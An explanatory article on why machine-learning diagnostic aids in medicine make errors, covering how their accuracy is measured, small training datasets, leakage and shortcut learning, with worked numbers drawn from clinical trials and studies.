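# Errors of machine-learning diagnostic aids in medicine and other limited-data settings: causes, safeguards and liability

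## What diagnostic aids do, and when an error becomes a harm

A diagnostic aid is a trained model whose output helps a person decide whether a patient has a condition or how urgent the case is. Developers train the model on many past cases with known answers, using a computer to adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs come close to those answers. Some aids are narrow classifiers that can only read chest X-rays. Others are large language models, systems trained on very large amounts of text, which will answer a clinician's question about almost any patient. All of them produce estimates, some of which are wrong. Sites with few patients are often the least able to notice these errors, because they usually use a model trained on patients from elsewhere and have little data of their own to test it with.

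### Four uses

The most modest use of a diagnostic aid is to put cases in order of urgency. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports on LungIMPACT, a randomised trial of this use in England. Software flagged abnormal chest X-rays among those requested by primary-care clinicians, so that a radiologist could read them first.

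Breast screening is the best example of an aid used as a second reader. Traditionally two radiologists read each mammogram, and radiologists are scarce. In the Swedish MASAI trial, according to Lund University, a model gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The model also marked suspicious spots on the image. When only one radiologist read the mammogram, the software in effect served as the second reader.

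Other aids run in the background of the electronic patient record. They compute a risk from diagnoses, vital signs and laboratory results, and raise alerts automatically. Warnings of sepsis or acute kidney injury work this way. The US Veterans Health Administration, the health service for former members of the armed forces, uses a similar model to estimate patients' risk nationwide. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an evaluation in which that model's false alarms increased over the years.

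The newest use is advice from a language model. Clinicians in 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics have used one that made recommendations about each patient as they saw them. Researchers tracked what happened when the model gave bad advice, and the results appear below.

### How far the tools have spread

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,430 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025, 331 of them in that year, according to Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*. Radiology accounted for 77.5% of the authorisations between 2023 and 2025. Lee and Youn warn that authorisation does not mean a device has been adopted, and their count includes updated versions of old products that went through a new submission. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device built on generative AI, according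 to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), so the language models that clinicians consult reach them by other routes.

In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 17% of US physicians reported using AI for assistive diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024, and 39% reported using it to summarise medical research and standards of care. (The survey's headline figure of 81% covers awareness as well as use; 72% had at least one use in their practice.) The 17% may be low because the two uses overlap. A physician who asks for the standard of care for a puzzling set of symptoms is partly asking for a diagnosis.

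Of 2,174 hospitals in a US survey, 31.5% had generative AI in their records system in 2024 and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year, according to *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* in Becker's Hospital Review. These figures cover all uses, including clerical ones. Older predictive models are more common, though small, rural and independent hospitals lag behind.

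### How evaluators measure an aid

To mark an aid's answers right or wrong, evaluators need a reference standard, meaning a test or expert judgement that they treat as the truth, such as a biopsy, a CT scan or a panel's verdict. In LungIMPACT the software and the radiologists' reports often conflicted, according to ReachMD's *AI Chest X-Ray Prioritization Did Not Shorten Lung Cancer Pathway* (2026), but the conflicts alone do not show which was wrong. A reference standard can also take years to arrive. The MASAI researchers counted interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, because the earlier reading missed some of them.

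Once evaluators have a reference standard, they can compute two rates. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the aid flags, and specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. Suppose both are 90%, and the aid assesses 1,000 patients in a specialist clinic and 1,000 in a screening programme. In the clinic, where other doctors have already picked out the suspicious cases, 20% of patients have the condition, compared with 1% in the screening programme.

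| Of 1,000 patients | Specialist clinic (prevalence 20%) | Screening (prevalence 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Have the condition | 200 | 10 |
| … and the aid flags them (true alarms) | 180 | 9 |
| … and the aid misses them | 20 | 1 |
| Do not have the condition | 800 | 990 |
| … and the aid flags them (false alarms) | 80 | 99 |
| … and the aid leaves them unflagged | 720 | 891 |
| All alarms | 260 | 108 |
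| Positive predictive value | 180 ÷ 260 = 69% | 9 ÷ 108 = 8% |

The last row holds the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the condition. A clinician looking at an alarm mostly wants this number, and it depends on the patients as much as on the model:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

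In the screening column, eleven out of twelve alarms are false, although the aid itself has not changed. Overall accuracy does not reflect this difference, because the aid is right about 90% of patients in both columns. A useless program that never flagged anybody would be right about 99% of the screened patients.

For a rare condition, most of the gain comes from specificity. In the MASAI trial, specificity was 98.5% both with and without AI, as epocrates reports. With that figure in the screening column, false alarms fall from 99 to about 15 and the positive predictive value rises to 38%. Sensitivity in MASAI was 73.8% under standard double reading and significantly higher with AI. *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (HealthDay, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, among nearly 106,000 participants.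 Given the trial's design, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) establishes that the AI-supported method was no worse on interval cancers, but not that it was better.

A model's sensitivity and specificity depend on its threshold, the score above which the aid flags a patient. Lowering the threshold catches more cases but also causes more false alarms. Plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it is the AUC. The AUC equals the probability that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so it is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. It does not depend on a threshold or on prevalence, so it could be the same in both columns of the table.

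Where should the threshold sit? Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, start from a rule that Pauker and Kassirer published in 1980. A doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds

harm ÷ (harm + benefit),

where harm is what treatment costs a patient who does not have the disease and benefit is what it gains for one who does. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%. The rule needs probabilities that mean what they appear to mean, and this property is calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about ten should turn out to have the condition. A model can rank patients well and still fail here. Halve every risk it predicts and the AUC stays exactly where it was, while any doctor who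 applies the 10% rule now leaves untreated everyone whose true risk lies between 10% and 20%.

A language model that answers in words has a threshold too, but nobody sets it openly. Liu and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with public weights, to sort patients from a well-known diabetes dataset into high and low risk, with no instruction on how to weigh missed cases against false alarms. It put 88% of the patients with diabetes in the high-risk group (a sensitivity of 88%), along with 51% of those without (a specificity of 49%).

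### From a wrong output to an injured patient

An error is a mismatch between a diagnostic aid's output and the reference standard, while a harm is something that happens to a patient. Either can occur without the other. A radiologist may dismiss a false alarm in a few seconds, or the same false alarm may lead to a scan, a biopsy, weeks of anxiety and a treatment the patient never needed.

Sebin and Karaman Sebin divide the path from error to harm into five stages. The first is an upstream weakness, such as unrepresentative data, a badly chosen target or a software change. In one of their cases, an algorithm used past spending as a proxy for medical need and so underestimated illness among Black patients. In the second stage, the weakness affects the model's behaviour, perhaps causing a missed case or an overconfident answer. In the third, a clinician accepts the output, questions it, checks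 it or never looks at it (and clinicians follow wrong advice more often than one would hope). That response changes a decision about testing, referral, treatment or discharge in the fourth stage. The fifth is harm, which can follow only if nobody has interrupted the sequence. Real events may skip stages or return to earlier ones.

The scheme is a proposal, and nobody has yet tested prospectively whether hospitals that use it injure fewer people. It is still useful for identifying how far a study followed the route from error to harm. Many studies stop at the model's answers or at doctors' decisions about written case descriptions. Incident reports sent to regulators do include injuries, but they lack a reliable count of how often people used the devices.

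The Kenyan clinics are an exception. Sebin and Karaman Sebin summarise a review of 1,469 encounters there, in which the reviewers judged the language model's recommendations actively harmful in 115 (7.8%). Of those recommendations, 67 appeared in the final documentation and 48 did not. In 118 encounters (8.0%), the reviewers recorded that the consultation had fully mitigated an existing risk. These counts cannot show whether the benefits offset the harms, because they don't measure how serious each case was. A later randomised trial with 9,691 patients extended to the fifth stage and found no significant difference in treatment failure at 14 days. The investigators attributed no serious adverse event to the model.

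Correct outputs can also fail patients when the health service cannot act on them in time. If a hospital has room for ten follow-up scans a week, the 108 alarms in the screening column fill almost eleven weeks of appointments, and the nine people who are ill wait among the 99 who are not. The aid was right about those nine, but some of them may still be diagnosed too late. Sebin and Karaman Sebin make the general point that a threshold that finds more cases can worsen care if it leads to more referrals than specialists can handle.

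LungIMPACT is a milder version of the same problem. With AI prioritisation, the median time for a radiologist to report an X-ray fell from 47 hours to 34, according to University Hospitals Birmingham's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*, but referral rates, treatment start times and the stage of cancer at diagnosis were comparable. ReachMD gives the median time to a CT scan as 53 days in both groups. Much of this is explained by the small size of the saving, since thirteen hours is roughly 1% of the median 44 days that patients with lung cancer in the AI group waited from X-ray to diagnosis. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer* notes that the trial ran in five NHS trusts and left the usual care pathway unchanged, so a hospital that also reorganised its scanning slots might do better.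 Woznitza and colleagues nonetheless advise against including such prioritisation when services deploy AI for X-rays from UK primary care.

### Diagnostic error without AI

An aid's errors need to be compared with those of doctors working alone, who also miss disease. *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023) estimated that 795,000 Americans a year die or are permanently disabled after a missed or late diagnosis, with a plausible range of 598,000 to 1,023,000. About 371,000 of these are deaths. The paper multiplied the yearly number of new cases of dangerous vascular events, infections and cancers by published rates of missed diagnosis and resulting harm, then scaled the result up to all diseases. More cautious assumptions about how many people fall ill lowered the total to 549,000. A later editorial, *Just how many diagnostic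 errors and harms are out there, really* (Newman-Toker, 2025), raised the estimate to about 909,000 (684,000 to 1,170,000). The increase comes from newer figures for the volume of medical visits and is not evidence that doctors have become worse.

Doctors miss or delay the diagnosis in 11.1% of patients with these dangerous diseases, and 4.4% of all patients with them suffer serious harm as a result. The rate of missed or delayed diagnosis is 1.5% for heart attacks, 17.5% for strokes and 62.1% for spinal abscesses. An aid with a sensitivity of 90% would miss 10% of cases, which is about as good as present care on average, but much worse for heart attacks and much better for spinal abscesses.

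Studies of individual hospitals confirm that diagnostic errors are common, but their estimates vary. Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse diagnostic events in hospitalised patients*, estimated that 7.2% of general-medicine inpatients at one US centre suffered a harmful diagnostic error, and 1.1% a severely harmful one. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* reported errors in 52 of 347 patients, 43 of whom (12.4% of all patients) came to some harm. The other nine were unharmed, so human diagnostic errors don't always cause harm either. Part of the variation between studies comes from method. Newman-Toker cites two emergency-department studies from the same pair of hospitals that compared following patients forward with searching old charts. Following patients forward gave a rate of harmful diagnostic events 18 times higher in one study,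 and a rate of deaths from misdiagnosis 27 times higher in the other.

Newman-Toker and colleagues counted only missed and late diagnoses in the national estimate, leaving out false alarms, needless tests and overtreatment. This gap matters for any comparison with a machine, because there is no human figure to compare with the 99 false alarms in the screening column.

Serious harm is also rare per visit. Newman-Toker and colleagues put it at about 0.08% of visits. If that US rate held in Kenya, which is only a guess, about eight of the 9,691 patients in the language-model trial would have suffered serious harm from misdiagnosis. If the model had halved or doubled that number, the change could easily have gone unnoticed.

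## How small training sets make predictions unreliable

Harmful errors can begin in the training data, where the simplest weakness is too few patients. A model trained on too few patients learns chance patterns that do not hold for other patients (overfitting). It is also unstable, because another sample of the same size from the same population would have produced a different model and given the same patient a different risk estimate.

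### Two samples, two risks

Suppose that 30% of people with a certain mix of symptoms and blood results have a disease. One hospital has records of 20 such people, nine of whom have the disease. Another hospital, which serves the same population, also has records of 20, but only three have the disease. Neither count is unusual for a sample this small. A model that follows its data closely will estimate the next such patient's risk at 45% if it is trained at the first hospital and 15% if it is trained at the second. If both hospitals scan patients whose estimated risk is above 20%, the first will scan this patient and the second will send them home. Both calculations are correct, and neither hospital's records show any sign of the problem. If each hospital had records of 2,000 such people, its estimate would fall between 28% and 32% about 19 times in 20.

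Real models use many predictors at once, which makes the problem worse because each extra predictor is another chance for an accidental pattern. The fitting procedure treats accidental patterns the same as real ones. The resulting predictions tend to be too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. Statisticians measure this with the calibration slope. They convert each predicted risk p to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and estimate what to multiply these values by to match the outcomes in new patients. A slope of 1 is ideal, below 1 the predictions are too spread out, and above 1 they are too close together. With a slope of 0.45 and no other bias, 73% of patients with a predicted risk of 90% will have the condition, as will 27% of those with a predicted risk of 10%.

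Small samples do two kinds of damage, which Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2026), in *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm*, take care to separate:

optimism = performance in the training data − performance in the target population

model degradation = performance in the target population − performance of the true model in the target population

The true model is the one that the same method and predictors would yield with unlimited data. A model that gives every patient the same risk has an AUC of 0.5 in both the training data and new data, so it has no optimism. If the true model would reach 0.76, the degradation relative to it is −0.26. Showing that a model performs as well on new patients as on the training patients therefore rules out optimism, but the model may still fail to use most of the information in the predictors.

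### How many patients a regression needs

For logistic regression, which gives each predictor a weight and adds up the results to get the log-odds, there is a formula for the minimum number of training patients:

n = P / ((S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S))

P is the number of parameters, or weights, that the developers consider estimating (a predictor with three categories needs two). S is the shrinkage factor. A value of 0.9 means the weights would have to shrink by 10% to suit new patients. R² is the Cox-Snell R², which measures how much of the variation in outcomes the model explains. For yes-or-no outcomes its maximum is below 1, about 0.48 when 10% of patients have the outcome.

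The likelihood-ratio statistic measures how much better a model fits its training data than assigning every patient the same overall risk would. Adding P worthless predictors raises this statistic by about P through chance alone. To limit chance to a tenth of the total, the statistic has to reach ten times P. It grows with the number of patients and the strength of the predictors, and the formula gives the number of patients needed to reach that value.

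With 20 parameters, S = 0.9 and R² = 0.1, the statistic must reach 200. Since R²/S is 0.111 and ln(1 − 0.111) is −0.118, n is 20 ÷ (0.1 × 0.118), or about 1,700 patients. If 10% of them have the outcome, there are 170 events. Each further parameter requires another 85 patients.

Fewer patients are needed when the predictors are stronger. *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* (Dhiman, Ma and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with 19 parameters and an R² of 0.356, for which the formula requires only 378 patients. It also applies two further criteria. The model's fit, measured by a version of R² rescaled to a maximum of 1, should fall by no more than 0.05 after correction for optimism, and the overall risk should be estimated to within 5 percentage points. These criteria require 488 and 232 patients, so the developers need 488, the largest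 of the three figures. In the 20-parameter example, the same two criteria require only about 780 and 140 patients, so the requirement remains 1,700.

No fixed number of events per predictor works for every model, though many researchers still rely on an older rule of ten. The case from Dhiman and colleagues needs fewer than five events per parameter. *Larger sample sizes are needed when developing a clinical prediction model* (Tsegaye, Snell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lung-cancer model that needs about 22, because its predictors are weak (an AUC of 0.68) and only 5% of people have the outcome. With 49 parameters, that model requires 21,586 participants.

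### Simulating the consequences of a sample size

The formula was derived for ordinary regression, and it aims at good calibration on average, whereas a developer has one dataset and gets one model. Riley and colleagues' 2026 framework addresses both limits by simulation, and it works with any method that learns from labelled cases. The user first specifies the predictors, how they vary together among patients, and a reference model that stands in for the truth. From these the computer generates a large target population, typically of at least 100,000 people, whose true risks are known. It then draws a training sample of the proposed size, builds a model exactly as the developers plan to, and measures how well that model performs in the large population. After about 1,000 repetitions, the user can see the range of models that a sample of this size might produce, and can try a different size.

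The worked example is a model for women with pre-eclampsia, a disorder of pregnancy with high blood pressure that can damage the mother's organs. The model estimates the risk of an adverse outcome before discharge, and doctors might transfer women with a risk of 50% or more to a specialist unit. It has nine predictors and ten parameters. In the example, 68% of women have an adverse outcome, and the reference model has an AUC of 0.76. Riley and colleagues compared training sets of 75 women and 456 women, where 456 is the minimum under the existing criteria. They tried ordinary regression; ridge and lasso, two penalised regressions that pull the weights towards zero; random forests, which average many decision trees; and gradient boosting, which adds trees one at a time to correct the errors so far.

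| Method | Mean AUC, 75 → 456 women | Mean calibration slope with 75 (95% range) | Mean calibration slope with 456 (95% range) | Chance of a slope between 0.9 and 1.1, 75 → 456 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.68 → 0.75 | 0.45 (0.17 to 0.83) | 0.89 (0.69 to 1.14) | 1% → 36% |
| Ridge | 0.70 → 0.74 | 1.80 (0.34 to 7.15) | 1.10 (0.82 to 1.50) | 15% → 45% |
| Lasso | 0.65 → 0.74 | 0.95 (0 to 3.18) | 0.99 (0.76 to 1.33) | 13% → 53% |
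| Random forest, shallow trees | 0.68 → 0.72 | 0.97 (0.60 to 1.42) | 1.63 (1.26 to 2.09) | 40% → 0% |
| Random forest, deep trees | 0.66 → 0.69 | 0.56 (0.33 to 0.75) | 0.62 (0.54 to 0.71) | 0% → 0% |
| Gradient boosting | 0.64 → 0.67 | 0.18 (0.07 to 0.24) | 0.22 (0.19 to 0.25) | 0% → 0% |

The lasso row shows how averages can mislead. With 75 women the mean slope is an excellent 0.95, but only because models with far too extreme predictions offset models with far too moderate ones. The slopes range down to 0, presumably because the lasso sometimes dropped every predictor. Riley and colleagues therefore recommend planning for assurance, the probability that a single dataset will yield an acceptable model. By this standard the usual minimum looks low. With 456 women and 31 events per parameter, ordinary regression had only a 36% chance of a slope between 0.9 and 1.1. A Bayesian form of ridge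 regression, which allows for uncertainty about how strong the penalty should be, needed about 1,000 women for a 90% chance of a slope within the looser limits of 0.85 and 1.15.

Ordinary regression trained on 75 women kept, on average, 88% of the reference model's net benefit, which looks good but is no better than flagging every woman without a model. Net benefit is the share of women correctly flagged minus the share wrongly flagged, with the second share weighted by the odds at the decision threshold. At a 50% threshold the odds are even, so both shares count equally. Flagging every woman would therefore give a net benefit of 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36, which is also 88% of the reference model's 0.41.

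The comparison between methods calls for some caution because the reference model was a logistic regression without interactions between predictors. Regression therefore had the correct form from the start, and the tree methods had to approximate it. Riley and colleagues varied the reference model's AUC between 0.71 and 0.82, which hardly changed the lasso results, but this does not test a reference model with a different form. Trees might do better where the true relationship between predictors and outcome is more complex. Even so, gradient boosting was also overconfident in the real cohort described below.

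When Riley and colleagues added ten useless predictors to the Bayesian ridge model with 75 women, the chance of keeping at least 90% of the net benefit fell from around 70% to 14%. Clinical datasets contain many variables that may be just as useless. Akaydın Gültürk and Genç (2026), in *Hematological Versus Clinical Predictors of Tumor Grade in Endometrial Cancer*, tested inflammation indices from routine blood counts in a cohort of 225 women. The panel reached an AUC of 0.533, which chance could easily produce, and adding it to ordinary clinical variables did not improve prediction. Such measurements cost nothing to collect, but each one adds noise to a model trained on a small dataset.

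In *Sample size calculation for training ensemble machine learning models on health data*, Mitsakakis, Liu and colleagues (2026) treated 13 large health datasets as whole populations, trained random forests and boosted trees on samples of many sizes, and built a calculator from the results. For one type of boosting, the calculator's estimate of the sample needed to reach 85% of the best possible AUC with 90% certainty had a median error of 25%. That target is less demanding than it sounds, because guessing already scores an AUC of 0.5. If the best AUC is 0.80, a model that reaches 85% of it scores 0.68 and has only 60% of the best model's advantage over guessing. The calculator also leaves out calibration, where the tree methods did worst in the pre-eclampsia example.

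### One patient's risk

A model can be well calibrated across a population and still give unreliable predictions for individual patients. In the pre-eclampsia example, the 95% interval around an individual's risk under ordinary regression averaged 66 percentage points wide with data from 75 women and 25 points wide with data from 456. Even with 456 women, someone with an estimated risk of 55% could easily have a true risk below the 50% threshold.

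Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, calculated the same kind of interval for a model of acute kidney injury. The usual criteria require 511 patients for this nine-parameter model, and the dataset had 795. The intervals were on average 17 percentage points wide overall, but 13 for White patients, 24 for Black patients and 35 for Asian patients. A dataset can be large enough for the population as a whole but much too small for some groups in it.

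More training data improves predictions for some patients more than for others. *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions* (2025) expresses a prediction's uncertainty as the number of comparable patients it effectively rests on. The paper reports large differences in this number between patients in the same clinical dataset, even among models with similar overall performance, and concludes that individual uncertainty can be substantial even after training on large samples. Patients with unusual combinations of features are the most likely to have few others like them in the data.

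### How far published models fall short

Dhiman and colleagues reviewed 119 logistic-regression models from July 2020. Nine of the studies justified their sample size. The reviewers could calculate the minimum sample size for 94 studies, and 69 of those (73%) fell below it. The median shortfall across the 94 was 75 events. The median AUC was 0.83 in the studies that were too small and 0.84 in those that were large enough, so a reader could not tell the two groups apart from the reported AUC alone.

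Machine-learning studies have not done better, although flexible methods usually need more data than regression. Tsegaye and colleagues examined 36 cancer studies from December 2022 and found that only one justified its sample size. Of the 17 that gave enough information to calculate the required sample size, only five reached even the minimum for regression, and the median shortfall was 302 events. *Overlooked and underpowered* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined radiomics, which extracts hundreds of numerical features from each medical image, and found that only 12 of 116 studies had enough training patients. The median training set had 150 patients.

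The radiomics figure is too favorable, because Zhong and colleagues counted only the features kept in each final model, a median of 14. The discarded features matter too, because any feature tested can match the outcome by chance, and selection tends to keep those that do. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis* therefore states that developers should count every predictor they considered at any stage. Counting only the final predictors is still common. *Etiological study of pulmonary infections following solid organ transplantation*, for example, divides 72 poor outcomes in the training set by the 11 predictors left after automated selection, gets about 6.5 events per variable, and calls the sample size fundamentally reasonable.

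*Beyond Sarcopenia* (Daza-Arana, Liscano and colleagues, 2026) describes a model to identify which of 130 adults in a Colombian cohort with long-lasting symptoms after COVID-19 had some limitation in daily life, so that clinicians could refer them for rehabilitation. An earlier version of the work had 97 candidate parameters, which would have required 6,855 participants. The researchers cut these to eight, which still required 566 participants, more than four times as many as they had. The AUC nevertheless looked respectable, at 0.794 in the training data and 0.748 after correction for optimism.

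Daza-Arana and colleagues then refitted the model on 500 resamples, each drawn at random with replacement from the same 130 people. At a threshold of 70%, 39 participants (30%) changed class in more than a fifth of the resamples. Whether the model recommended a referral for these people depended heavily on who else was in the training data. A developer who checked only the optimism, which was small at 0.046, might have concluded that overfitting was under control. Daza-Arana and colleagues conclude that nobody should use the model for individual decisions. Gradient boosting had almost the same AUC as the other methods in this cohort, but its calibration slope was 0.486.

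Small image datasets can mislead in a similar way. In *Impact of Dataset Size on 3D CNN Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Classification*, researchers trained neural networks to recognise bleeding in the brain from as few as 20 scans with a bleed, and some of the smallest sets gave deceptively high AUCs. A team that stopped at its first encouraging result would not have known that the AUC was misleading.

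### What the remedies fix

Penalised regression is the standard response to a small dataset. In the pre-eclampsia simulations with 75 women, ridge regression, a form of penalised regression, cut the average error in an individual's risk from 15 percentage points to 11 and raised the AUC from 0.68 to 0.70. Calibration remained unreliable, with only a 15% chance of a good slope. Dhiman and colleagues explain that developers must estimate the strength of the penalty from the same few patients, so some samples lead to too much shrinkage and others to too little. A penalty therefore reduces the typical exaggeration in predictions, but the result still depends on which patients happen to be sampled. Choosing a few predictors in advance, on clinical grounds, may help more. It reduced the number of participants the Colombian team needed from 6,855 to 566, which was still more than they had.

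Transfer learning starts from a model trained on a larger dataset and adjusts it to local patients. In its simplest form, the hospital keeps all the old weights and re-estimates only the overall level and spread of the risks. By the formula, with the same R² and S as before, estimating one slope instead of 20 weights requires about 85 patients, although estimating the overall risk to within 5 percentage points at a prevalence of 10% requires about 140. This adjustment cannot correct the order in which the old model ranks patients. If an important predictor works differently in the new hospital, the hospital has to re-estimate that weight, which requires more patients.

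Pretrained image models apply the same idea to networks with millions of weights. A network that has already processed a large collection of images can detect edges, textures and shapes, so developers need the local scans only to learn how those features relate to the disease. If the network turns each scan into 1,000 numbers and the developers fit an ordinary regression to them, the formula gives a required sample of about 85,000 patients. That figure is only a rough guide, because the formula was not designed for this setting, but it shows that developers will need a strong penalty or far fewer features, and that they will again have to choose either one using a small sample.

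Pretrained tabular models, such as TabPFN, have been trained on huge numbers of artificial tables. The user supplies local patients with known outcomes, and the model predicts a new patient's outcome without further training. Pretraining favors patterns that are plausible in tables generally, which should make extreme fits less likely. But the model's only information about how a given blood test relates to a given disease at this hospital comes from the rows supplied. Seventy-five rows still contain little of that information, and two different sets of 75 would still give the same patient two different risks. Riley and colleagues did not include pretrained models in their 2026 comparison, but their method would suit these models. Developers could adapt the model to many training samples in turn and measure how much each patient's predicted risk changes. For images, they would have to draw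 those samples from a large existing archive, because nobody can specify a reference model for a scan.

Synthetic data covers two different practices. One is oversampling, in which developers create artificial cases of a rare condition by blending real ones, so that the two classes are equal in size. Daza-Arana and colleagues cite simulation evidence that this does not improve discrimination and severely distorts the predicted risks, most of all in small samples. The distortion is easy to understand. If a condition affects 10% of patients and the developers raise it to 50% of the training data, the model will predict risks as though half of all patients had it. Lowering the threshold finds more cases without this side effect. (Oversampling before setting aside test patients also leaks information into the test, as *Why Radiomics Rarely Reaches the Clinic* notes.)

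The other practice is to generate artificial patient records from a model of the real ones. These are useful when privacy rules restrict access to the originals, and Riley and colleagues used about 1.6 million of them to plan the pre-eclampsia study. But artificial records can only repeat, with variations, what the real patients showed. A million records based on 75 women would still contain the chance patterns of those 75 women, and a model trained on them would look far more certain than data from 75 women can justify.

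Pooling across hospitals is the only remedy here that adds real patients. Seventeen hospitals with 100 patients each could together reach the 1,700 required in the worked example. Federated learning lets them do this without moving their records, by exchanging updates to a shared model. Pooling reduces random sampling error, but the hospitals may still differ in how ill their patients are, which machines they use or how they record a diagnosis. Giving each hospital its own baseline risk adds 16 parameters, which raises the number of patients required from 1,700 to about 3,060 if R² stays the same. If the hospitals share a single baseline instead, the model will fit their average, and a small clinic that differs from that average will contribute too few patients to shift it.

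Pretraining can reduce the number of local patients needed for training, sometimes to none if a hospital uses the model as supplied, but the hospital still needs local test data. It has to check whether the predicted risks match what happens to its own patients, and this requires patients with a known diagnosis. Pretraining does change how a small site should use its data. Daza-Arana and colleagues decided against setting aside a test group because 26 patients would have given an AUC uncertain by about 0.20 in either direction, and removing them from the training data would have weakened the training. A site that leaves a pretrained model unaltered can use all 130 patients for testing, although even that may be too few if the condition is rare.

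## Why accuracy falls outside the training data

A model trained on data from thousands of patients can still do much worse in a clinic than in its developers' tests. Sometimes the test was too easy because the same patients appeared in the training data (leakage). Sometimes the model relied on traces of the scanner or the hospital instead of signs of disease (a shortcut), or learned to predict a label that differs from the condition doctors need to find. A sound model can also do worse on patients unlike those in its training data (dataset shift). Adding more data of the same kind fixes none of these problems, and one model can have several of them.

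### Leakage

*Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images* (Vasilev, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that screens photographs of the retina for 15 conditions, including glaucoma, diabetic eye disease and signs of lupus. In the main internal test, its AUCs ranged from 0.95 to 0.997. On 68 images from an outpatient clinic, it classified 44 correctly (64.7%). Since 35 of those images were normal, a program that labelled every image normal would have scored 51%.

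Part of the explanation is how the researchers divided their 20,351 images. They assigned images to training and testing at random, so photographs of the same patient could end up in both groups. The pattern of blood vessels in a retina is nearly unique and changes little over time, so a large network can learn to associate one eye's pattern with a diagnosis. It will then give the right answer when the same eye appears in the test, but that association won't help it diagnose a new patient.

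The researchers then repeated the test with patients kept apart. Their software searched for near-duplicate images, traced the vessels in each photograph, and assigned two photographs to the same patient if at least 25 points on the vessels matched. All of a patient's images then went to the same side of the split. Three newly trained versions of the model scored much lower:

| Average over the conditions | Split by image | Split by patient |
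|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.976 | 0.934 |
| Average precision | 0.976 | 0.642 |
| F1 | 0.931 | 0.623 |

Average precision is the positive predictive value averaged over the thresholds at which the model picks up each further case. F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value at a single threshold, and is high only if both are high. The AUC alone might have hidden how much leakage mattered, because it can be high even when false positives far outnumber true cases. An AUC of 0.934 means that a random image without the condition outranks a random image with it 6.6% of the time. In a test set of nearly 4,000 images, about 260 unaffected images would score above a typical case, and the rarest conditions had only about 20 cases. F1 for lupus, hypertensive damage and atherosclerosis fell from above 0.90 to between 0.32 and 0.42. Some leakage may remain even so, because the software cannot match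 photographs in which the vessels are hard to see.

Leakage inflated the internal scores but does not explain all of the model's errors in the clinic, where it found disease in 15 of the 35 normal eyes and misclassified 9 of the 33 diseased ones. Vasilev and colleagues attribute 8 to 12 percentage points of the accuracy gap to the larger share of normal eyes there (51%, against 21% in the internal test). That estimate looks too high, because at the clinic's error rates, a return to the internal mix would raise accuracy only from 65% to about 69%. Most of the gap comes from the model's higher error rates in the clinic. The researchers also suspect unfamiliar cameras, although they write elsewhere that the clinic belonged to an institution that had supplied training images and used the same devices. The model could do worse at a clinic with no such connection.

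### Shortcuts

Training adjusts a network's weights to use whatever features separate the sick from the healthy in the training images, whether or not those features relate to the disease. Scanners differ in contrast and noise. Hospitals print different letters in the corner of an X-ray, and staff use portable machines for patients too ill to walk to the radiology department. The network can use any of these differences that correlates with the diagnosis.

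Suppose developers pool 1,000 chest X-rays from a hospital where 34% of the images show pneumonia with 1,000 from a hospital where 1% do. A model that scores images only by hospital, with a higher score for the first, reaches an AUC of 0.79 on the pooled data. Within either hospital its AUC is 0.5, because all the images there get the same score.

Those rates are close to the ones in the 2018 study that made the problem widely known. Zech and colleagues trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where about 34% of the images showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health, where about 1% did. The network had an AUC of 0.93 on new images from those two sites but about 0.82 on images from Indiana University. Another network correctly identified which hospital system an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many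 developers took images of infected patients from one collection and images of uninfected patients from another, so a network could separate the two groups by recognizing the source. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee showed in 2021 that networks trained on such data relied partly on text markers at the edge of the X-ray and on the patient's position, and did worse on images from other hospitals.

The retinal model could also have relied on similar shortcuts. Early checks showed that models could use camera artefacts, so the researchers masked everything outside the circular image of the retina, including logos and borders. Differences in colour and sharpness inside the circle are harder to remove. The rare cases of lupus, hypertensive damage and atherosclerosis came mainly from one group of clinics in two Russian cities, so the model could have scored well on them partly by recognising those clinics'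 cameras. Splitting the data by patient would not reveal this, because images from the same cameras would appear in both the training and test data.

The model's highest AUC was for cataract, a clouding of the lens, which lies in front of the retina. Vasilev and colleagues think the model was partly detecting poor photographs. Cataract does blur photographs, so this might work fairly well in a clinic with good equipment and careful staff, but a patient moving can also cause blur.

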